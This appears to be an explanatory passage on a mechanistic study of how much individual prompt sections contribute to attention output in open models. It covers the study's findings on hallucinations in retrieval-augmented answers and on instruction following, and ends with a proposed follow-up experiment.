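Shifting attention weights always affects more than one section. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, avoid this by changing what a section contributes after the softmax. For a section s, its contribution to the attention output at one position in one layer is:

cₛ = Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ vₕⱼ Wₕ, summed over all heads h and all tokens j in s

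Here aₕⱼ is the attention weight, vₕⱼ is the value vector and Wₕ is the head's output matrix. Because the formula includes value vectors, attention sinks with short value vectors add little to cₛ. Researchers can shrink, remove or enlarge cₛ without changing the direct contributions of other sections in that layer. The change still affects later layers, including what other sections contribute there.

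Chen and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One experiment used hallucinated answers from RAGTruth, in which a model had misreported a supplied document. They cut each answer off just before the false statement and had the models continue. With the document's contribution intact, the models chose the fact the document supported in about 62% of cases. Removing that contribution lowered the figure to between 7.7% and 13.5%.

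Removing any large contribution might disrupt a model, so they also ran a control. They took facts that the models had already reported correctly and removed the contribution of either the evidence or other text. The models gave the correct fact in only 12.5% to 45.8% of cases when the evidence's contribution was removed, compared with 95.8% to 100% when the other text's was. The effect is therefore specific to the evidence, although the percentages are consistent with a test of only about two dozen facts per model.

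Chen and colleagues next tested whether strengthening the evidence's contribution could correct errors. They found points in the RAGTruth answers where the models preferred an unsupported word, then added that contribution multiplied by a factor β. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length.

| | No addition | Evidence, β = 1 | Evidence, β = 4 | Random vector, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
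| Supported word is the model's first choice | 0.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Continuation states the supported fact | 28.8% | 41.2% | 57.5% | 25.0% |

Strengthening the evidence doubled the proportion of continuations that stated the right fact, while the random vector didn't help. The remaining errors tended to be cases where the model initially favored the wrong word strongly. This sample was also small, with around 80 cases across the three models.

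For contextual hallucinations, these results suggest that the model makes too little use of the relevant section. Over-focusing could still be the reason, since too much attention to something else could have weakened that section's influence. But the researchers corrected many of the errors without reducing any other section's direct contribution, so excess attention elsewhere isn't needed to explain why the correction worked.

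The same method can change how much instructions contribute. In a separate set of tasks, the prompt included a rule about how to respond, such as what format to use. All three models kept to the format every time when the rule's contribution was intact, but less than 5% of the time when it was removed. These experiments measured only how well the models followed the rule, so they don't show whether weakening it made the answers more accurate.

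That last measurement would test the over-focusing hypothesis directly, and researchers could make it with the *CLAWS* prompt. They would halve the contribution of the guidelines while a model writes its solutions, then count the errors. For comparison, they would separately make an equally large change in a random direction and halve the contribution of a neutral section of the same length. If over-focusing on the guidelines causes errors, halving their contribution should reduce errors more than either comparison. Doubling their contribution should also make the model fail on some problems it normally solves.
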